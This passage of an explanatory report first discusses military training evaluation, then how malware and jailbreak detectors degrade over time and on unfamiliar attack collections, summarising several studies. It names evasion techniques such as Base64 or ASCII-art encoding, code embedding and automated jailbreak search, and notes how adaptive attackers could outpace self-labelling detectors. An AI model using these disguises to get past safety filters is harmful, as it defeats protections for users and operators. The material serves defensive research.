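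*U.S. Combat Training, Operational Art and Strategic Competence*, the think tank CSBA's summary of its 2008 report, describes the hope that realistic training would give most people the proficiency that survivors had gained "by luck or innate talent". But practice can't supply luck or innate talent. If weak pilots die early because they lack ability, ten simulated missions will mainly help commanders identify and reassign them. That could still be valuable, since in a simple model by Weiss, a side that sent only its best tenth of pilots into combat could sustain an exchange ratio of 10 to 1.

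### Aggressors and Red Flag

The Air Force dealt with the unfamiliar enemy first. In October 1972, too late to affect the war, it formed its first Aggressor squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The squadron flew the T-38, which resembled the MiG-21 in size and performance, and later the F-5E, a closer match. Its pilots studied Soviet tactics, and its radar controllers learned how Soviet controllers directed an interception. The pilots then flew against ordinary American squadrons. According to Leading Edge Airpower, the Aggressors generally followed Soviet tactics until the two sides met in a turning dogfight, and then fought however they liked.

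Red Flag addressed inexperience as well. Richard "Moody" Suter, an Air Force staff officer who had flown more than 200 missions in the Phantom, wanted to give pilots their first ten combat missions in training. The first exercise began on November 29, 1975, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Flag* (2000). Rusing describes how it worked a few years later:

1. A visiting squadron, part of the "Blue" force, helped to plan the missions months ahead and then moved to Nellis as if deploying to war.
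2. Its crews flew one mission to learn the range, and then practised against the Aggressors.
3. Over the following days they attacked defended targets while "Red" forces opposed them with fighters, simulated missile sites and jamming.
4. Each day ended with a debriefing of both sides, in which camera film and computer traces of the flights made it hard for anyone to exaggerate.
5. The last mission was a mass strike involving every unit. Some crews who had been "shot down" also had to hide in the desert and wait for rescue.

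Even the Air Force's practice enemy was partly out of date. A spokesman for the range told an interviewer that its simulated defences were perhaps five to eight years behind those in Europe, and probably close to what pilots had faced around Hanoi at the end of the Vietnam War.

Suter warned that the results might never be measured. Rusing reports results in terms of activity: more than 65,000 flights by the end of 1979, and more than 26,000 crew members trained, counting some more than once. There were also 24 major accidents, a rate of 21.8 per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 6.3 for the Air Force's tactical command as a whole in 1979. Participants praised the training, and some still tell the exercise's staff that their first combat was "not as hard as Red Flag", but neither the figures nor the praise shows whether more of them survived.

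The 1991 Gulf War doesn't settle the question either. Coalition pilots shot down 42 Iraqi aircraft and lost one to a MiG, but From Balloons to Drones, an air-power history site, attributes this success to a combination of training, better awareness of the enemy's position, technology and the nature of the enemy. The historian Brian Laslie argues that Red Flag was the most important improvement of the period, according to *The US Air Force's Lethal Master Plan*, a review in The National Interest. But nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the survival of pilots who had been to Red Flag with that of similar pilots who hadn't. Even that comparison wouldn't separate the effect of practice from that of a more realistic enemy, because Red Flag gave crews both at the same time.

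### Ukrainian recruits trained abroad

Since 2022, Britain and other allies have trained tens of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers outside Ukraine, many on infantry courses lasting a few weeks. The threat at the front has changed faster than it did over Vietnam. In 2022, small drones mostly found targets for artillery. By 2024, cheap drones carrying explosives had become one of the main causes of casualties. Both sides jammed the radio signals that steered them, and Russian units then began using drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Even a soldier who had been well trained to rely on a jammer would be unprepared for these.

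Soldiers have complained to journalists that courses abroad taught too little about drones, or assumed air support that Ukraine didn't have. Instructors have since added more material on drones and trench fighting. Like the Army's interviews about Iraq, these complaints are better evidence of gaps in the training than of what caused casualties.

Ukraine doesn't publish casualties by place of training, so outsiders can't compare losses among soldiers trained in different places. A simple comparison could also mislead, because several of the brigades that attacked prepared Russian defences in the summer of 2023 were newly formed and had trained abroad. Their soldiers had little experience and an unusually dangerous job, as well as possibly outdated training. A fairer test would compare recruits who took a course before its instructors added material on drones with recruits who took it afterwards,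 including only those who joined the same brigades in the same months.

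## Malware and jailbreak detectors tested on later attacks

In a time-ordered test, researchers train a detector only on examples from before a chosen date and score it on newer ones. This measures how well the detector performs as attacks change after its training.

Researchers developed the method on malware, software written to do harm, such as a phone app that steals banking passwords. The largest collections of Android malware now span twelve years, while the main dated collection of jailbreaks covers ten months.

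### Why a shuffled test flatters a detector

Developers normally test a detector on examples kept out of its training. The easiest way to choose those examples is at random. In tenfold cross-validation, a common form of this, developers shuffle the whole collection, split it into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

Shuffling gives the detector information it couldn't have had in real use. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code because their authors copy and adapt earlier versions. Suppose a new family appears in June 2016 and the collection holds 50 of its programs. After shuffling, about 45 of them land in the training set, and the detector easily recognizes the other five. A detector trained in 2014 and used in 2016 would have had to classify all 50 without having been trained on any of them.

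Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters for Android. They used 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from the public archive AndroZoo. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded the rest. About 10% of the apps were malware, in line with most estimates for Android as a whole.

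They then ran two published detectors on these apps. Drebin looks for features in an app's files, such as the permissions it requests, while MaMaDroid looks at which of the app's functions call which others. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of threats caught, or 100% minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

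The detector in the earlier example, which caught 80 of 100 attacks but flagged 45 of 900 harmless messages, has a precision of 64% and an F1 of 0.71.

In tenfold cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the same detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Drebin scored higher, at 0.76, when they tested it on apps older than its training data, probably because a detector trained on later members of a malware family can usually detect the earlier ones.

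### Rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. In each test period, the harmless apps and the malware must come from the same dates. If the harmless apps are newer, they will use newer Android functions, and the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of safe apps from dangerous ones.
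3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world.

The last rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is. The detector with an F1 of 0.71 was tested on one attack for every nine harmless messages. If the proportions were reversed, it would still catch 80% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless messages, but almost all of its alarms would be correct and its F1 would rise to 0.89. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware. Miss rates and false alarm rates don't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in this way, so they are easier to compare across studies.

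Shuffled tests that follow the other two rules are still useful because they estimate how well a detector would do if nothing changed. The gap between that score and the time-ordered one is a rough measure of how far performance falls because of change. It is rough because the detector in the shuffled test trains on examples from all three years, so it sees more data as well as newer data.

A single score for two years can hide a steady decline, so Pendlebury and colleagues score the detector month by month and then average the results. They call this measure the Area Under Time, or AUT:

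AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_(k+1)) + f(x_k)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(x_k) is the detector's score in test month k, and N is the number of months. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the averages for each pair of adjacent months are 0.8 and 0.6, and the AUT is their mean, 0.7. The 0.58 and 0.32 above are AUT scores over 24 months. Other researchers have adopted the measure, and *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection contest that ranked its entries by AUT.

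An average still doesn't show how performance declined, because a detector that scored a constant 0.7 would have the same AUT as the one in the example. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) therefore also report AUT for shorter periods in an extended version of *TESSERACT*. They again trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it over four years, using a larger collection of 259,230 apps. Its AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth.

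### Malware detectors over twelve years

These results are now old, but newer ones look much the same. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best of them on familiar apps, LightGBM, produced these results:

| Apps tested | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
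| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–14, kept out of training | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Results varied widely from year to year within the later periods, so a user couldn't have predicted the miss rate for any one year from the period averages. But the increase is too large to leave any doubt that the miss rate rose.

LightGBM's threshold for raising an alarm hadn't moved, but it gave the newer malware lower scores. It missed more malware and raised fewer false alarms, as a human observer would be expected to do after starting to demand stronger evidence. The detector had also become worse at telling malicious apps from harmless ones. Haque and colleagues report how often it gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. This fell from 99.6% to 74% in 2016–17 and was 78%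 in 2018–25. A lower threshold would therefore have caught some of the missed malware but raised more false alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained Drebin on a mix that was half malware. Its average recall rose from 48% to 74%, but its false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested malware detectors on 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025 and found that they got worse on later apps whether they read an app's code or watched what it did. With features from the app's files, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 on apps from the training period to 0.40 on somewhat later apps and 0.36 on much later ones. With features from running the app in a sealed-off test environment, it fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25. Combining both sets of features with the structure of the program gave 0.93, 0.40 and 0.48, a partial recovery on the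 much later apps. Part of the fall in F1 may reflect years in which malware was scarce in the archive, for the reason behind the third rule.

A detector's training can become outdated because malware shows new features, such as calls to a software library that didn't exist before, or because the old features come to mean something else. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, separated these two causes on Android and Windows malware and found that new features mattered little. Most of the loss in performance came from shifts in features the detectors already used, so adding new features without rechecking the old ones wouldn't have helped much.

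Retraining on new apps helps a great deal. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps with correct labels, its AUT over two years rose from 0.58 to 0.82, though some of that gain may come from having more examples, not just newer ones. But the researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day, so labelling the 71,988 apps in the test would take 900 days, longer than the test itself. Labelling just the 1% of apps about which Drebin was least certain still raised its AUT to 0.71, and those 709 apps would take about nine days to label.

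The size of these effects doesn't generalize to other threats. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Harmless apps also change as Android does, so the drops in performance don't reflect attackers' ingenuity alone.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the time-ordered test to universal jailbreaks of chatbots, which are reusable texts that a user can combine with almost any harmful request. Their data contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

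The researchers built their detector by further training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the first month of data. They set it to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The detector still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks, far better than the malware detectors did on later attacks. But 55 misses in 1,000 may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely. The overall rate also combines new jailbreaks with old ones still in circulation. If half the jailbreaks in the last month were in the detector's training data, and it still missed only 0.2% of those, it must have missed nearly 11% of the others. Piet and colleagues don't report misses separately for new and old jailbreaks, so the true figure for new ones could be higher or lower.

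The false alarm rate has to be very low because almost all prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a service that handles a million prompts a day receives 1,000 jailbreaks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector also flags about 1,000 harmless prompts, so roughly half of its alarms are wrong. At 1%, it flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, and only one alarm in eleven is right.

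Any detector misses fewer attacks when it is allowed more false alarms, so miss rates measured at different false alarm rates aren't comparable. The table gives miss rates at two false alarm rates.

| Training and test period | Misses at 1% false alarms | Misses at 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First month only, tested on all later months | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| First month only, tested on the last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
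| Retrained weekly with human labels, all later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels, all later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |

### A nine-month delay before release

Suppose a company trains a detector on January's jailbreaks, tests it on other prompts from January, and then takes nine months to approve and release it. In the test, the detector misses 2 jailbreaks in 1,000, which may be an accurate measure of its performance in January. But if jailbreaks change as fast as they did in these data, it will miss 55 in 1,000 on the day it is released. If attackers send 10,000 that day, 550 will get through, rather than the 20 the company would expect from the test.

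Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so the safety training of chatbots in use also often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. A separate detector is much quicker to update, which is one of the main reasons to have one.

Much of the rise in misses may have come early in the nine months, so a shorter delay could lead to more than a proportional share of the increase. A steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would have averaged about 2.9%, but the actual average was 4.2%. This is weak evidence, because the average has a margin of two percentage points either way.

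After release, the trend in misses depends on whether the company updates the detector. If it never does, misses will tend to keep rising, and the first day will probably be one of the best. If it starts retraining the detector at release, misses will fall over the following weeks, and the first day will be the worst. A chart of the misses would then look like the record of a recruit learning on the job, although the detector gained only newer data from practice. Soldiers who trained long before they deployed could show an early peak in casualties for the same reason.

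### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Weekly retraining with human labels would be far too expensive for a large chatbot service. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method where people label only the first month of data. After that, the detector labels each week's prompts itself, and the researchers retrain it on all the data collected so far, treating its labels as correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as with human labels.

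A detector can learn from prompts it has labeled itself because each new jailbreak tends to resemble the last. For example, suppose a simple detector flags any prompt that shares at least half its wording with a known jailbreak. In March, attackers replace a third of an old jailbreak's wording. The detector still flags the new version and is retrained on it. In April, attackers replace another third. A detector that hadn't been retrained would miss this version because only a third of the original wording remains. The retrained detector flags it because two thirds of the wording matches the March version.

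If the attackers had replaced two thirds of the wording at once, both detectors would have missed the new version. The self-labelling detector would also have labelled it harmless and trained on that mistake, which could make the next version even harder to catch. The method therefore depends on attacks changing slowly and on the detector already being good when it starts labelling.

Piet and colleagues tested how easily it breaks by giving people only the first week of data to label instead of the first month. With so little data, the self-labelling detector couldn't reach a false alarm rate of 0.1% at all. At 0.3%, its miss rates were as follows:

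| Time between retrainings | Own labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A detector left unchanged after the first week also missed 4.5%, so self-labelling every two months brought no improvement. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the self-labelling detectors did worse, missing between 2.5% and 3.7%, compared with 2.0% for the unchanged detector. The retraining interval made little difference when humans supplied the labels, which suggests that the detectors' own labels caused the problem, not the retraining.

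Retraining on fewer prompts can also increase misses. The researchers retrained the detector on only the half of each week's prompts it was least certain about, using its own labels. At a false alarm rate of 1%, misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than with no retraining. The same approach had worked well for malware, where Pendlebury and colleagues supplied correct labels, but a detector that labels its own training data is most likely to mislabel the prompts it finds hardest.

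Ten months may also be too short to see the method fail. CL-Malware is an Android detector that updates itself partly with its own predicted labels. According to *MARD* (2026), its F1 stayed at about 90% from 2017 to 2019 and then fell to 71% in 2021. A company that judged it on those first three years would have trusted it too much. The size of the fall is uncertain, because *MARD* reports 71% accuracy for 2021 and *Moirae* (2026) reports 61.5%. Both papers also propose rival systems, which adds to the uncertainty.

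### Looking for the effect of a jailbreak

For jailbreaks that look like nothing seen before, Piet and colleagues designed a second method, which they call active monitoring. It ignores the wording and checks whether a text makes a model give harmful answers that it would otherwise refuse. It works in three steps:

1. A moderation program reads the chatbot's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
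2. If the answer is harmful, a language model splits the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text, one at a time, and sends each to a small chatbot. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it labels the text a jailbreak.

Each of the ten requests is for a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. A prompt built for a single purpose often makes the chatbot give the same harmful answer whatever request it contains. The system counts kinds of harm instead of harmful answers to avoid misclassifying such a prompt as a universal jailbreak.

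On the 2023 data, active monitoring did worse than the self-labelling detector. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all attempts. The second figure matters less because many of those attempts had failed. However, active monitoring's performance stayed constant over the ten months.

Active monitoring showed its advantage on attacks generated by software. Everything in the 2023 data was written by people, so the researchers also tested GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text that jailbreaks a model. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, the self-labelling detector caught 14% of GCG's and 10% of AutoDAN's, despite its almost perfect record on ordinary jailbreaks. Active monitoring caught 79% and 51%. Whether the attacks changed slowly or suddenly mattered more here than the number of months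 since training.

Active monitoring can complement the self-labelling detector. It caught three quarters of the harmful jailbreaks that the detector had missed in the main data. It is too slow and expensive to run on every prompt, and it acts only after the chatbot has answered, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks for people to label.

Detectors that judge attacks by their effects can still become less reliable as attacks change. In the tests by Kamol and colleagues, features of an app's behaviour held up no better over time than features of its code. *Moirae*, which also judges Android apps by running them, stayed roughly 87% to 92% accurate from 2017 to 2021, but by 2021 it missed about 23% of malware, partly because some apps do harm only under conditions that the test doesn't create. Active monitoring could fail in a similar way if a jailbreak worked on the chatbot under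 attack but not on the small one that the system uses for its checks.

### How far to trust the jailbreak figures

Piet and colleagues describe their data as real user interactions, but this is only partly true of the jailbreaks. About 900 come from posts on forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked and relabelled these by hand. The other 3,000 come from a simulation based on 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them.

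Each day, the simulation picks ten templates. Half the time it imitates a novice, who chooses among popular jailbreaks with a probability proportional to their net votes. The rest of the time it imitates an experienced user, who chooses the jailbreaks gaining votes fastest. This is a reasonable guess about how jailbreaks spread, but nobody has checked it against what people sent to chatbots. If experienced users make up much less than half of attackers, old jailbreaks will remain common for longer and a detector will lose accuracy more slowly than it does in the simulation.

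The simulated data are also less varied than the number of prompts suggests, because each template appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the ten months, the last month would have about 390 of them, and a 5.5% miss rate would mean about 21 misses. A single popular template that the detector didn't recognise could account for all 21. The false alarm rate is also based on very few errors, since 0.1% of one month's harmless prompts is about two prompts. Piet and colleagues ran their main comparison ten times but most other experiments only once, so another run might well give a miss rate quite different from 5.5%.

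The study probably also makes the decline look smaller than it is, because the researchers took the harmful requests from the same collections throughout. A detector could have caught some new jailbreaks by recognising the request inside.

The test may also be unfair because Meta's original training data for the detector's language model could have included later jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on only the first month of their data, but Meta released the model in 2024, when the jailbreaks of 2023 had been public for months. A detector built entirely from material available in March 2023 might have missed more attacks. The same problem affects *Moirae* if the models it relies on were trained on text about the malware in its test. As more detectors use large language models, time-ordered tests need attacks that are newer than the underlying model.

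The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. This was true of their data, because people wrote these jailbreaks to get past chatbots' safety training before the detector existed. An adaptive attacker would look for the detector's weak spots and could make the sudden changes that self-labelling can't follow. The study also leaves out attacks that span several messages and those written for one specific request.

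A company using a detector also has to choose its threshold in advance, based on whatever harmless prompts it has. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may give a different false alarm rate on another. The detector could therefore get worse if ordinary users changed what they ask, even if the attacks stayed the same.

All the jailbreaks date from 2023, and newer evidence of this kind is hard to find. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cites Piet and colleagues for the claim that detectors can deteriorate substantially as attacks change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used real jailbreaks to test whether a monitoring program could identify a change in a detector's scores, and it did so in 17 of 20 trials. But the researchers introduced the change themselves at a chosen moment,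 and they say this doesn't test change as it happens over time.

That experiment also points to a limit on such monitoring. Attacks designed to fool one of the detectors received scores close to those of harmless prompts, so a program that monitors only the scores would detect nothing unusual. The same could happen with a new jailbreak that a detector scores as clearly harmless, and the detector's owner would then have to learn of the problem from people who examine the chatbot's answers.

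## Jailbreak detectors tested on unfamiliar attack collections

A detector may miss an attack because attackers invented it after the detector was trained, or because the training data left out an older kind of attack. For example, Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, is decades older than ChatGPT, but a detector trained only on plain English may not recognise a request for bomb-making instructions written in it. Retraining the detector every week on the latest attacks wouldn't help unless some of them used Base64.

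Time-ordered tests mix these two causes, because only some later attacks are of an unfamiliar kind. Researchers can isolate the effect of unfamiliarity by ignoring dates and keeping whole kinds or sources of attack out of the training data.

### Leaving out one collection at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public collections containing about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful help, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads while doing a task. The harmless prompts included ordinary questions and emails from the energy company Enron.

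Fomin's detector uses the internal state of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. The detector multiplies each number from the last layer by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. Fomin tested it as follows:

1. Set one collection aside.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
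3. Score it on the collection set aside.
4. Repeat until every collection has been left out once.

This is leave-one-dataset-out testing. It took 17 rounds, because Fomin merged two collections of attempts to extract a password.

In ordinary cross-validation, the detector scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. On unfamiliar collections, this fell to 91.2%, so it misranked about 22 times as many pairs. The drop was similar with Gemma-3-27B, at 8.0 points, and about twice as large with two smaller Qwen models. Part of the drop may come from how Fomin combined the scores of 17 separately trained detectors, since a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

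Accuracy on individual collections also fell, and that measure doesn't have this problem. The comparison was possible for six collections that came with their own test sets, though the two columns use different samples from each collection.

| Collection | Accuracy, collection included in training | Accuracy, collection left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
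| Qualifire (40% attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (37% attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The miss rate on Mosscap rose from 0.5% to 20.6%, and the false alarm rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Because both rates rose, a higher threshold for raising an alarm can't be the only explanation.

The detector did worst on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, catching 42.8% of them. It caught 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks, and its accuracy was 63.1% on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables. HarmBench dates from 2024, and the detector missed most of it despite having trained on attacks published in 2025.

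The type of attack doesn't explain these results, because AdvBench also consists of direct harmful requests and the detector caught 90.8% of them. But when Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training, detection across the two fell from about 70% to 45%, so training on one had evidently helped with the other.

### What the detector had learned

Six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a detector can label these prompts correctly just by recognising which collection they came from. For example, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same instruction to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A detector could get all of Mosscap right by learning that one word, but the word would not help it on any other collection.

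Fomin trained a second program to name the source of a prompt from the activations. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It was right 96.6% of the time when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which translates activations into a longer list of features that are easier for people to interpret.

Fomin then measured how much each of these features depended on a single collection:

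r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in a detector trained on all the collections, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when collection i is left out. If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one collection is left out, its retention r_j is 3%. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, and for Llama it would be 7 at 30% and 28 at 70%.

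Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one collection contains a real kind of attack, features that detect it will also lose weight when that collection is left out. Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the detector's performance, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

Seven attempts to close the gap failed. The most revealing one removed the 16 patterns in the activations that best identified the source of a prompt. This lowered accuracy on unfamiliar collections by 1.75 points overall, while removing random patterns made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a collection therefore seems to help identify attacks too. For instance, the change of language in a set of multilingual jailbreaks identifies the source but may also be part of the attack.

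### The guardrail that caught 12 attacks in 100

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger drop. They write that guardrails such as Meta's Llama Guard have a reported accuracy of up to 95%, but that performance can fall to 12% on unseen attacks.

The 12% comes from a preliminary test of the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The researchers took 100 unsafe prompts in plain language and rewrote each one in three ways. Llama Guard flagged 72 of the originals, 50 of the versions that split the request into pieces for the chatbot to join together, 20 of those that embedded it in computer code, and 12 of those that encoded it in Base64.

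The fair comparison is between 72% and 12%, because the 95% is an accuracy figure from elsewhere and the test contained no harmless prompts. With only 100 prompts, the true rate for Base64 could be from about 7% to 20%, which is still far below 72%. The test counted only whether Llama Guard flagged a prompt, although a Base64 message does no harm if the chatbot can't decode it, and a company could decode Base64 before checking it.

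These unfamiliar attacks weren't new. The papers Yang and colleagues cite for them date from 2023 and 2024, and Meta released its eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard in 2024. A detector that still catches most jailbreaks nine months after its training could fail from the start on an old code it never learned.

### Learning from unusual prompts

The remedy proposed by Yang and colleagues is to detect unfamiliar prompts and learn from them. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, on about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts. They also used 17,176 jailbreaks to teach it what unusual input looks like. For each new prompt x, the system calculates its distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

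d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here, f(x) is the model's numerical representation of the prompt, μ_c is the average representation for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the training prompts vary little. If the prompt's distance from the nearer class average exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates a small set of the model's parameters.

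The researchers tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks made by ten methods and on 954 ordinary prompts. The system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. It then typically needed two updates, each on one example, to reach its best detection rate on held-out attacks of the same kind, though the hardest kind took 38. Llama Guard typically needed four when updated in the same way. The new system's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. After the researchers updated a single copy on all ten kinds in turn, it caught every held-out attack.

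These results probably overstate how well the method would work in use. The published precision implies that the system also marked about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, as unfamiliar. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, it would mark about 36 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak, and someone would have to tell them apart before each update. In the experiment, the system updated itself only on jailbreaks it had correctly recognised, so harmless prompts marked by mistake never affected its updates.

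This detector may also have learned a shortcut, treating some prompts as unfamiliar simply because they were long. The researchers trained it only on ordinary prompts shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks run to hundreds of words.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Another approach is to use a more broadly capable model as the detector. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialised detectors with general-purpose language models, which they simply asked to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, a third of them clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of such prompts.

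The paper's main table appears to have two headings swapped, because its separate results for direct prompts match the column labelled as jailbreaks. With the headings corrected, some of the results are:

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful prompts caught | False alarms on direct harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
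| DeepSeek V3 (general) | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

LLM Guard caught four fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful requests made openly. It caught none of the prompts written in Base64 or hexadecimal, according to the team's post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that such detectors learn the surface patterns of known jailbreaks. A general model that can decode Base64 can understand the request and judge it, even without training to detect that disguise.

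The argument is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. General models were trained on enormous amounts of text, probably including many published jailbreaks, so these attacks may have been more familiar to them. The comparison on direct requests also puts LLM Guard and Prompt Guard at a disadvantage, because they were built to detect jailbreaks and injections. GPT-4 had an advantage because the researchers had used it for the first round of labelling. The wording of the question can also matter a great deal. When Fomin used four different ways of asking Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of injections, with false alarm rates from 0.5% to 18.9%.

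*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor that tested 33 systems, supports only part of the argument. On plain harmful requests, the best specialised detector caught 94.9% and the best general model 93.5%, which is not a significant difference. On prompt injections, two specialised detectors caught more than 92%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, not injections.

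General models did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. When a harmless request was written in the style of a jailbreak, the median false alarm rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for specialised ones. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of these harmless prompts. Newer or larger models also improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, and rarely caught more attacks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of attacks, compared with 90.5% for GPT-5.2.

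Nearly every system failed on ASCII art, in which the attacker draws the letters of the request with keyboard characters. General models caught a median of 10.1% of these prompts. Their broad ability helps only if they can read the request. As with Base64, a miss matters less if the chatbot can't read the request either, and Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether the attacks worked.

### The worst figure and ordinary traffic

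Reporting only the lowest result from tests of many attacks exaggerates a detector's weakness. If a detector had a 50% chance of catching each prompt, and researchers tried ten kinds of attack with 100 prompts each, the lowest detection rate would be about 42% by chance alone. But a drop from 72% to 12% is too large to be chance. Llama Guard really is bad at detecting Base64 attacks, though this result doesn't show how well it detects most attacks.

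How much this matters depends on who is attacking. If one attack in 100 uses Base64 and the rest are plain requests, Llama Guard's overall detection rate falls only from 72% to 71.4%. If attackers learn that Base64 works and all switch to it, the rate falls to 12%. The average rate is therefore more useful for judging protection against careless misuse, while the worst-case rate is more useful when an attacker can try one disguise after another.

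None of these studies measured detectors on real traffic. Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out results may be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the collections don't resemble what users send. False alarm rates are uncertain for the same reason. A reader of the BELLS post argued that harmless users don't write jailbreaks, so flagging every prompt that looks like one would do little harm. The BELLS team replied that some people use convoluted prompts for fiction. The reader wanted to know how many very harmful questions a detector would catch, counting only questions the chatbot would answer and keeping the false alarm rate on real traffic very low. Measuring that would take records of real conversations, which outside researchers seldom have.

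## Fixed lists of attack prompts as safety tests

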